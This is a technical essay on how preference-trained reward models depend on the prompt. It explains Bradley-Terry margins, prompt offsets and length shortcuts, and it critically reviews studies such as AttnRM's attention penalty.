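# Prompt dependence of reward margins in preference-trained reward models

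## Reward models, reward margins and three ways a score can depend on the prompt

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), that estimates how good the response is for that prompt. Developers of large language models use these scores in place of human judgement because paying people to read every response a model produces during training would cost too much. The prompt here means everything the response answers, including earlier turns of a conversation.

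Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A network can therefore get many of these comparisons right from the responses alone, and its rankings may then be wrong when the same two responses appear under a different prompt. Researchers have proposed several training methods to make the gap between two scores depend more on the prompt. It is hard to tell whether a given reward model needs such a method, partly because "the score depends on the prompt" can mean at least three different things, only one of which changes how the model ranks two relevant answers.

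### From pairs of responses to a score

Reward models are trained as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

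Developers collect preferences by having the language model write two responses to one prompt and asking a labeller to pick the better one. Comparing responses is easier than grading them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a labeller who may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident about which of two responses is more accurate. Some labelling interfaces offer a graded scale. An early one at the AI company Anthropic had eight points, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that developers still reduce the answer to a binary label before training.

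The label "chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the one it was paired with, and both may be wrong. Labellers also often disagree. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement on such choices at about 65%. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a standard recipe in which the labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) into the score.

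To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors such as sports teams. Each competitor has a hidden strength, and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. With responses as the competitors, the probability that a labeller prefers y1 to y2 is

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

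where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. That is the same as minimising, on average over the dataset, the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two scores are equal, the model assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. With a lead of 3, the loss is 0.05. If the chosen response trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

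The sporting analogy is loose, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that would justify it: every response has a fixed true value for its prompt, each labeller's impression differs from that value by some bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that a response in a reward-model dataset is typically compared only once. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models from users' votes, had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A single comparison gives almost no information about a response's strength, so the network has to predict the strength from features of the text.

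### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling: generate N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

π is the language model in training, π_ref is the version that training started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without this penalty, the language model would drift toward unusual text on which the reward model's scores mean little. The traditional training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A newer one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops one of PPO's auxiliary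 networks and instead compares each response with a group of other responses to the same prompt. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes GRPO as achieving competitive results with simpler infrastructure.

All of these uses come down to comparisons within one prompt. The central quantity is therefore the reward margin, the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

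margin = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The sign of the margin gives the ranking. Preference accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of labelled pairs in which the sign is correct. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, also uses a stricter measure, in which the preferred response must outscore all three other responses.

In reinforcement learning the size of the margin matters too. The language model that maximises the objective above has the form

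π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Dividing this expression for y1 by the same expression for y2 removes Z(x). What remains is the original ratio of the two probabilities, multiplied by exp(margin / β). A wider margin pushes the language model harder towards the higher-scoring response.

### The prompt offset

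Now suppose that a reward model adds to every score some amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Perhaps it scores everything generously under cheerful prompts and stingily under legal ones. This amount is a prompt offset, and it has no effect on the margin:

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

Adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt also leaves unchanged anything that depends only on margins. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists the Bradley-Terry loss, preference accuracy and the best-of-N choice. Rafailov and colleagues add the outcome of reinforcement learning, because two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal language model. In the formula for π, the offset multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β), so it cancels.

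A reward model's scores can vary widely between prompts, and this variation may not matter. Bradley-Terry training does not constrain it, whereas training on numerical ratings does, because that loss penalises any gap between the average score and the average rating for a prompt. The variation does matter when someone selects data by comparing scores across prompts.

### Losing score under the wrong prompt

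A reward model's score can also depend on whether the response is relevant to the prompt, as it clearly does in released models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings, and scored each one under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random. For ArmoRM, an open reward model with about eight billion parameters, the average score dropped by 3.65 standard deviations under the mismatched prompts, and 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with the 20% expected by chance. For Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, a model of similar size, the average dropped by 1.09 standard deviations, and 88% of responses scored highest under their own prompt.

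It is tempting to conclude that these models take the prompt into account when they rank responses. That does not follow, and a toy model is enough to show it. Let

r(x, y) = g(y) + 5 if y is on topic for x, and r(x, y) = g(y) otherwise,

where g(y) is a score for the response by itself. Take two answers to a question about baking bread, with g = 2 for the first and g = 1 for the second. Under the bread question they score 7 and 6. Under a question about tax law they score 2 and 1. Each answer has lost 5 points, a huge drop by the standards of this model, and the margin is 1 in both cases. The Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers the first answer is 0.73 under either prompt.

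A little algebra gives the general rule. Write drop(y) = r(x, y) − r(x′, y) for what a response loses when prompt x′ replaces prompt x. Then

margin under x − margin under x′ = drop(y1) − drop(y2).

A mismatch test like the one on HelpSteer2 estimates the average drop. The margin changes only if the two responses' drops differ, and they can be equal even when the average drop is 5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that each drop includes c(x) − c(x′), so part of it may come from the prompt offset. These offset differences should mostly average out over many randomly drawn prompts, but they can decide an individual comparison. They cancel exactly in drop(y1) − drop(y2).

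Topic sensitivity affects the margin when one response is off topic. If the second bread answer had been about tax law, the scores under the bread question would have been 7 and 1, and the margin 6. This helps weed out irrelevant replies. But when the same competent language model writes two responses to the same prompt, both will usually be on topic, and the bonus then works just like an offset.

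### A margin that changes with the prompt

Sometimes the right ranking of two relevant answers depends on who is asking and why. Zhou and Li give an example with two explanations of "armed robbery", one a terse and highly formal definition and the other long and casual. Both are on topic for either prompt, but the terse answer is better if the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the casual one is better if it asks for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop.

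A reward model that handles this pair correctly might score the two answers 7 and 5 under the legal prompt and 4 and 6 under the workshop prompt, so that the margin moves from +2 to −2. The toy model from the bread example cannot do this, because its margin for this pair is the same difference between two values of g under either prompt. It therefore gets one prompt right and the other wrong, or ties the two answers both times. Pitis and colleagues think such situations are common, perhaps the majority. For example, the best answer to a technical question may depend on the reader's education, and the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor.

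Some evidence suggests that the margins of trained reward models move less than they should when the prompt changes. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, examined QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two of its training datasets. They computed the margin for each pair of responses under the original prompt and then under other prompts from the same dataset. The new margins were still centred on the original values. They conclude that the margin depends mainly on the responses.

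This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A randomly drawn prompt tends to make both responses irrelevant, and it is hard to say what the correct margin between two irrelevant responses is. If one is clear and the other is garbled, perhaps the clear one should still score higher. The armed-robbery pair is a sharper test because if the margin stays the same there, it must be wrong under one of the prompts.

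### Shortcuts and qualities that deserve credit

The garbled answer raises a problem for every method of making margins depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues divide the margin into a prompt-free part, which stays the same whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related part, and they regard a large prompt-free part as a sign of prejudice. That is a fair description for some features of a response, and length is the standard example. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* explains that people tend to prefer detailed and comprehensive answers, which contain more words, so length comes to predict the labels. A network that learns to add points for length will do well on its training pairs, but it will also add those points when the prompt asks for a single sentence. Length is then a response-only shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the labels but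 isn't what makes the response good for its prompt.

Other features of a response can predict the labels because they are part of what makes it good. An answer is worse under almost any prompt if it contradicts itself or adds 17 and 25 to get 32, so a reward model can correctly penalize these errors without using the prompt. One way to test whether a feature affects quality or only correlates with it is to change that feature and leave everything else alone. Correcting the sum improves the answer, while adding three paragraphs of padding only makes it longer.

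Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Under a strict reading, hardly any judgement about a response is basic. Even correct arithmetic is not always better, since a teacher might ask for a worked solution with a deliberate mistake for pupils to find. In practice, it seems more useful to credit a quality from the response alone if it improves the response under nearly all the prompts that the response could plausibly answer. Correct arithmetic and coherence easily meet this standard, but length and a formal tone do not.

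The margin alone does not show why one answer scores higher. If one answer leads another by 1 point under every prompt tried, the lead may come from a correct sum or from 200 words of padding, and in both cases the whole margin is prompt-free. A training method that shrinks whatever stays constant across prompts will shrink the reward for the correct sum as well as for the padding, unless it has another way to distinguish them.

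## Why Bradley-Terry training can settle on the responses alone

A reward model that never uses the prompt can reach the same Bradley-Terry loss on its training data as one that uses it well. The core of the argument, given by Mao and colleagues, is that the loss falls whenever the margin grows in favour of the chosen response, whatever makes it grow. Different training examples also nearly always contain different responses, because there are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold.

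These two premises are enough for a small proof. Suppose that every response in the dataset appears under only one prompt. Take any reward model r(x, y), however well it uses the prompt, and define

g(y) = r(x_y, y),

where x_y is the one prompt under which y appears. For every training pair, g(chosen) − g(rejected) equals the margin under r, so the losses are equal too, yet g takes only the response as input. It makes no difference if the dataset compares four responses to one prompt in several combinations, because each of the four still has a single prompt. Short replies such as "Yes" and stock refusals do recur under different prompts, so the assumption is not perfectly true of real data, but such replies are probably a small share of most datasets.

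A small change to the dataset would break the tie. Suppose it contained the two explanations of "armed robbery" twice, with the terse one chosen under the legal prompt and the casual one chosen under the workshop prompt. A function of the responses alone gives the pair a single margin m, so its loss is −log sigmoid(m) on one example and −log sigmoid(−m) on the other. The average loss is lowest at m = 0, which is no better than guessing. A model that uses the prompt can bring the average close to zero. Ordinary preference data rarely includes such examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a reward model's behaviour away from the labelled data is learned, and that nobody has observed whether it is right.

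So far, g could be a lookup table that is useless on new responses. The argument matters in practice only if the responses alone also predict the labels of new pairs. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) gives a simple example in which the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, so a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The paper proves that ordinary training cannot always separate such shortcuts from a response's quality for its prompt. The proof uses an extreme case in which quality and shortcut are perfectly correlated, so a model can shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction. In real data the correlation is imperfect, because some short answers win, and those pairs carry information about what the labellers wanted. How much a model relies on a shortcut therefore depends on how common such pairs are and how much the model learns from them.

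### How much the responses reveal about the labels

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measured how much response length helps predict which response people prefer. They trained T5-base, a small language model, to predict the preferred response and compared its predictions with those of the same model trained without any input. The improvement, in bits, is the amount of usable information in the input. Perfect prediction of a balanced label would give 1 bit.

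On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments with upvotes as the labels, the full input gave 0.117 bits of information and the difference in length alone gave 0.066. A predictor that is equally confident about every pair supplies 0.117 bits if it is right about 70% of the time, and 0.066 bits if it is right about 65%. On the helpfulness part of HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with crowdworkers' preferences, length gave 0.037 bits, which corresponds to about 61% accuracy for such a predictor. With length already known, the text still added 0.069 bits on SHP and 0.079 on HH. Some of that extra information may come from other features of the responses, so these figures don't show how much the prompt contributes.

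*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports smaller effects in HH, where length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on preference. Chosen and rejected responses were also both close in meaning to the prompt, which fits the assumption that most pairs are on topic and that relevance seldom decides the label. The two sets of results are compatible, since a feature that is right 61% of the time is a weak predictor for any single pair. But a network can combine many weak features, including ones nobody has measured. For instance, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. The preference for text from Tulu, an open family of language models, was stronger in reward models trained on Tulu's preference data.

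A shortcut can also work well in reinforcement learning. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) replaced the trained reward model in PPO with a score based purely on length. The resulting language model had a win rate of 56% on one dataset and 64% on another, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. This could be because the trained reward models had learned little besides length, or because the evaluation itself favours long answers.

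### How an easy feature can weaken the training signal

Length may also be easier to learn than suitability for a prompt. A model can tell which response is longer from the responses alone, but to judge whether a response suits a lawyer or a group of teenagers, it must relate the response to the prompt. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about reward models for questions with images. It attributes these models' reliance on text partly to a general tendency to learn easy features first, and an image contains far more fine detail than a sentence. The argument is weaker for written prompts, which a pretrained language model already processes well.

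Once an easy feature has opened a gap between two scores, the rest of the training signal from that pair shrinks. Let m be the lead of the chosen response. For any parameter θ of the network,

∂loss/∂θ = −sigmoid(−m) × ∂m/∂θ.

The factor sigmoid(−m) is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1 and about 0.047 at 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining, because pairs that the model already separates confidently contribute almost nothing. Suppose the chosen response leads by 3 because it is longer, but it is also the only one of the two that follows an instruction in the prompt. A parameter that would make the score depend on that instruction gets less than a tenth of the gradient it would get if the two responses had equal scores.

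The same formula also gives more weight to pairs that the length shortcut gets wrong. A pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.953, about twenty times the weight at a margin of +3. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time. A model that uses only length then minimises its loss by scoring the longer response log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher. Pairs that fit the rule have a weight of 0.2 and pairs that break it have a weight of 0.8, so the exceptions supply half of the total weight despite being a fifth of the data. Training therefore strongly reinforces any feature that explains why the shorter response won, and suitability for the prompt could be that feature. But memorising the exceptions also lowers the training loss, and the formula does not favour either solution.

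### Updates also depend on how far apart the responses are

The margin is only part of what sets the size of an update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, start from the usual design, in which the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final internal state: r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b. For the weights w, the size of the gradient is exactly

sigmoid(−m) × ‖h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)‖.

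At equal margins, a pair whose internal states are 10 units apart therefore has five times the gradient of a pair 2 units apart. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound, which assumes smoothness, but they also measured the gradients directly. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, gradients grew with distance. On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs, where two solutions may differ by a single wrong step, had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

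Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by the running average distance divided by the pair's own distance, so that close pairs count for more. They tested it with two base models and two training datasets. In all four combinations, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Accuracy on the harder chat pairs barely changed.

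None of these experiments varied the prompt, so the connection with prompt neglect is an inference. Two responses that differ greatly in length or format probably have distant internal states in the reward model, while two that differ only in whether they meet one condition in the prompt may have very similar ones. If so, the model learns more from the first kind of difference in ordinary training. The gains on reasoning pairs only weakly support this connection, since a model can detect many reasoning mistakes without the prompt.

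### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines what happens to the exceptions. It uses two datasets in which people judged responses to their own prompts. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, and 21 language models wrote the first-turn responses. Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs in the English subset used, and a single language model wrote every response.

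For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, on 25 different subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from the other five, and all of a user's pairs were included or left out together. The researchers measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the correct choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. To find out what predicts memorisation, they fitted a small neural network to features of the pairs and used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

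On PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. Its average contribution was 0.44 for unseen pairs, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity together and 0.11 for how strongly the user preferred one response. The reward models favoured responses from particular language models, mostly those that users also liked. When a response from an unpopular model won, the reward models did badly on unseen pairs but much better on pairs from their training data. Similarly, the reward models favoured longer and more complex responses by default, and memorised pairs in which the simpler response won. At least some of the training signal from these exceptions therefore led the reward models to memorise pairs rather than learn a better rule.

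On Community Alignment, the models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave. The models never received this information and could infer it only from the users' prompts and choices. This user-sampling result is an artifact of how the dataset was assembled, but it isn't a response-only shortcut and may even involve close use of the prompt.

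Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models most heavily memorised the pairs on which users had a strong preference. This is surprising because the weight of an easy pair falls quickly. On PRISM, the training loss included a term for the strength of the user's preference, which may explain part of the association, but the same association appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. The weight of a pair never reaches zero, and they suggest that widening the margin on easy pairs is a safe way to keep lowering the total loss.

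These models were small, and the researchers deliberately trained them for three passes over the data, although held-out accuracy peaked after one, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. A well-tuned reward model probably memorises less. A smaller repeat with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The analysis measures associations, so it cannot show that authorship or length caused any particular score.

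### Removing part of the prompt

A more direct way to find out how much a reward model needs the prompt is to take it away. Li and colleagues did this with the image in visual questions, leaving the written question in place. They fine-tuned InternVL2-8B, an open model for images and text, on three preference datasets, with these results for preference accuracy in-distribution:

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
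|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | With image | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without image | Without image | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| With image | Without image | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A model that never had access to the images lost only 1.2 points on average, so high in-distribution accuracy is almost no evidence that a model uses the image. Accuracy without images stayed high on test sets balanced for length, so length was not the main reason for it. In POVID, the rejected responses are correct answers with false details inserted, and the models could recognise the insertions from the text.

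The shortcuts failed out of distribution. Models trained and tested with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on data from their own source and 68.1% on data from the other two. Li and colleagues then divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the pairs it got right. Some of the pairs it got wrong may be difficult or mislabelled, which would make both models fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so 39.5 points probably overestimates the shortcut's effect.

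In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed mathematics questions from the reward model's input at test time. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy across four test sets was 66.5% with the questions and 66.1% without them. The language model alone scored 64.4%. Changing the numbers in a question, or pairing a solution with a different question, disturbed the scores more than removing the question did, so the reward models did use the question when one was present. A worked solution usually repeats the relevant quantities, so much of it can be checked without the question. These reward models had also learned to predict whether a single solution was correct, without Bradley-Terry comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry loss can't be the only reason a reward model can work without the prompt.

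### What the argument leaves open

Because r and g have the same loss, the loss permits a model to neglect the prompt but does not favor that outcome. Whether a network ends up closer to r or g depends on its starting weights and what it learns first.

The reward model starts from a pretrained language model. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that a useful score requires understanding the prompt and what would be an appropriate response, and that developers fine-tune large language models because they already have this understanding. The internal state that produces the score therefore depends on the prompt before preference training begins, and the loss does not push the network to remove that dependence. This may help explain why released reward models score most responses highest under their own prompts, which would be impossible if the score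 depended only on the response. But the same internal state also carries information about length and style, and training can make the margin depend mostly on that information. A model that relies on length and style may still use the prompt, since combining the two sources of information may be more accurate when they lead to errors on different pairs.

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that the training data causes some of the reliance. When they gave more weight to pairs that a text-only model ranked wrongly, average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Adding more data of the same kind seems less useful, since their experiments with different amounts of VLFeedback showed that dataset size was not the decisive factor.

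Varied data helps when the variation breaks the link between a feature and the label. If half the prompts call for brief answers and half for long ones, length alone doesn't predict the label, and a model can use it only by taking the prompt into account. Other kinds of variety don't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts improved reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were alike. But each response in such a comparison still has only one prompt, so g fits those labels exactly as well as r does. To rule out g, a dataset has to include the same responses under different prompts, with labels that change with the prompt.

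## Masked conversations and a penalty on attention

Reward models that scored mathematics solutions did almost as well without the question. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on conversations in *Lost in the Context*. They fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on the 161,000 training pairs in HH. They then deleted a growing share of each validation prompt, starting from the beginning of the conversation, and measured preference accuracy with what was left.

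| Share of the prompt deleted | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 72% |
| 50% | 71.88% |
| 90% | 68.48% |
| 97% | 61.84% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and relies mostly on the response. The order of deletion weakens this conclusion, because the request that both responses answer is usually in the last turn of a conversation, which is deleted last. Their own analysis supports this objection. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, mark the parts of long HH prompts that matter for judging the responses, and these parts were most common near the end.

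In a 300-token conversation, deleting 90% leaves 30 tokens, enough for a complete question, while deleting 97% leaves nine. Deleting the first 90% lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points, and deleting the next 7% lowers it by another 6.6 points, as one would expect if the model makes good use of the final question. The experiment shows that the model can do without most of the earlier conversation, but perhaps the labellers could have too. Deleting the same number of tokens from the end, or only the parts that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant, would have separated the two explanations.

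*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) repeated the test on HH with the prompt and response joined into one sequence. Accuracy was stable at first and dropped sharply after 80% of the sequence had been deleted. This version is even harder to interpret because the deletions eventually reach the response.

### Attention maps and edited prompts

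Dou and colleagues also examined attention inside the model. In each layer of a language model, every token gathers information from itself and the tokens before it. Attention weights, which add up to one, set how much it takes from each. The reward model computes its score from the last token's state, so that token's attention is a natural place to check whether the model neglects the prompt.

On the HH validation set, no fifth of the prompt got more than 7% of the attention in any group of layers. The whole prompt got about 15% on average, compared with about 10% for the response. Nearly all the rest went to two special markers, one at the start of the input and one at the end of the prompt. Dangal and Shakya (2026) note in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that heavy attention to the opening tokens is common in language models,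 whatever those tokens mean. The second marker comes after the whole prompt, so its internal state can contain a summary of the prompt, and attention to it may be an indirect way of using the prompt.

Two more maps compare pairs that the model ranked correctly with those it ranked incorrectly on the out-of-distribution benchmark RMB. Dou and colleagues say that the model attends more to the prompt when it is right. But the shares in each map add up to one within the prompt, so the maps show only how attention is spread over the prompt, not how much the prompt gets in total. The first fifth of the prompt got about 26% of the prompt's attention in correct cases and 17% in incorrect ones. This could mean that giving early turns less attention causes mistakes, or that the two groups contain different kinds of conversation.

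The edited prompts provide more direct evidence. In one conversation, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and the response recommends meal prepping and a variety of whole foods. The reward model scored this response 3.06. Dou and colleagues then rewrote the conversation so that the user asks for tips on reducing their environmental impact. The response no longer answers the question, but its score fell only to 2.91.

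In another conversation, the user wants a laptop for work, and the response lists three gaming laptops. The response scored 1.52 when the last turn asked for laptops "suitable for everyday office work" and 2.36 when it asked only for "a few more laptops", although an earlier turn still mentioned work. The model apparently used the last turn but not the earlier one.

Both cases are hand-picked and track the score of a single response, so part of the change could be a prompt offset. Dou and colleagues' best evidence about the margin comes from RPR, a dataset by Pitis and colleagues in which changing the scenario reverses which of two responses is better. The reward model reversed its ranking in only 19% of cases. This is a demanding out-of-distribution test because HH contains few such reversals, but a model that ranked the responses well under both scenarios would have passed it.

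### How AttnRM changes the loss

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. Both use the raw attention scores from which a layer computes its weights. If s_i is the raw score that the last token gives to token i, then the attention weight is

a_i = exp(s_i) / [sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j].

The first term, which training increases, is the strength S(x, y), the average of s_i over all prompt tokens and all layers. If this were the only term, the model could easily increase it by giving enormous scores to a few tokens. Dou and colleagues observed this, and suspected that these tokens were useful only on the training set.

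They therefore added a disparity term D(x, y), which measures how far the prompt tokens' scores spread around their average, much like a standard deviation. Training lowers it. (The printed formula adds up the layers here instead of averaging them. Taken literally, it would penalise strong attention even when it was perfectly even, so this is probably a misprint.) The full loss for a pair is

Bradley-Terry loss − (λ/2) × [S(x, chosen) + S(x, rejected)] + (μ/2) × [D(x, chosen) + D(x, rejected)],

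with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.2 in the main experiments.

Not every part of a prompt deserves attention, so the final version applies both terms only to relevant tokens. Dou and colleagues split each prompt of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments. They showed GPT-4o each segment along with the full prompt and both responses, and asked whether the segment mattered for judging the responses. Only segments for which GPT-4o answered "yes" count towards S and D.

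A weakness of this loss is that raising the raw scores does not necessarily raise the attention weights. If a prompt token with a score of 1 and a marker with a score of 3 are the only tokens, the prompt token's weight is 0.12. If both scores rise by 2, S improves by 2 but the weight is still 0.12. In practice, the prompt's share of attention did rise, averaging about 13% on RMB in the standard reward model and 33% in AttnRM. Most of this increase was attention that had gone to the two markers, since the response's share also rose slightly, from 12% to 15%.

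### Accuracy, win rates and the component ablation

After training on HH, AttnRM was more accurate than the standard reward model on all four out-of-distribution test sets:

| Test set | Standard | AttnRM |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 60.21% | 62.59% |
| SHP | 52.05% | 53.97% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 56.24% | 58.08% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 66.68% | 68.31% |
| Average | 58.80% | 60.74% |

The gain is consistent but small. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and is unrelated to attention, reached an average of 60.05%. Combining WARM with AttnRM gave 60.90%, only slightly more than AttnRM alone.

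Dou and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models with PPO, and had GPT-4o compare the language models' outputs on 100 prompts per task. The language model trained with AttnRM won 36 comparisons and lost 20 against the one trained with the standard reward model on harmlessness, won 38 and lost 22 on helpfulness, and won 62 and lost 29 on summarisation, with the rest tied. The summarisation lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but some of the leads over other methods could be, such as 47 wins to 42 losses against WARM on the same task.

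Dou and colleagues attribute the summarisation result to the need to use the prompt, which is reasonable, since a summary is only good if it matches the text. But GPT-4o, the judge, was asked to assess the "potential harm" of the two summaries, and wasn't asked whether they were faithful to the post. GPT-4o also chose the segments used to train AttnRM, so AttnRM may have picked up some of GPT-4o's preferences.

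The ablation removes one component at a time and repeats the comparison with the standard reward model. Win rates leave out ties:

| Version of AttnRM | In-distribution win rate | Out-of-distribution win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the strength term | 54.65% | 54.12% |
| Without the disparity term | 56.12% | 61.95% |
| Without marked segments | 57.53% | 62.79% |
| Segments marked by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.64% | 62.82% |
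| Segments marked by GPT-4o | 63.79% | 65.14% |

Strength contributes most and marking the relevant segments adds something, which makes sense. But the underlying percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons per row, and more than 40% of those were ties. The standard error of each win rate is then roughly five points, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The experiment also lacks a useful control, which would apply the same terms to the segments that GPT-4o called irrelevant. If that helped as much, the gain would have little to do with the content of the prompt. Dou and colleagues did vary λ and μ, and too much weight on attention strength made the reward model worse at judging the responses.

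### Does more attention change the margin?

The added terms reward attention to the prompt under both responses, and this can leave the margin exactly where it was. Consider a simplified model with one attention layer, whose output determines the score linearly. Let u_i(x) be what a full unit of attention to prompt token i would add to the score. In this kind of language model, tokens only gather information from earlier tokens, and the prompt comes before the response, so u_i(x) is the same for both responses. The prompt's direct contribution to the margin is

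sum over prompt tokens of [a_i(x, y1) − a_i(x, y2)] × u_i(x).

If a prompt token has u = 4 and its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3 under both responses, both scores rise by 0.8 and the margin does not change. The extra attention has produced a prompt offset. The disparity term may encourage this, since it pushes the attention under each response towards the same even pattern.

A real reward model has many layers, and later ones can combine information from the prompt with information from the response. More attention to the prompt makes more prompt information available to combine, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss may lead the model to use it. But the two new terms don't require the model to do so. They also don't account for the indirect route, in which response tokens gather information from the prompt and pass it on to the last token, so a model can use the prompt heavily while S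 is low.

Research on other language models suggests that attention is only a rough guide to a token's influence on the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two 2019 studies. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between a token's attention and gradient-based measures of its importance.

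In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced single words in prompts and measured how much the model's answer changed. The best attention-based score, which follows the strongest route from a word to the answer through all the layers, correlated with these changes at 0.52 to 0.68. The average attention from the answer position, which is close to what AttnRM raises, did significantly worse on eight of nine datasets.

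The most favourable evidence comes from *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026). When small language models had to retrieve one fact from a long text, their attention to that fact explained 35% to 58% of the variance in their loss. But Liu measured attention in only the eight heads (parallel units within a layer) that focused most on the fact in a short text, and describes the relationship as predictive, not causal.

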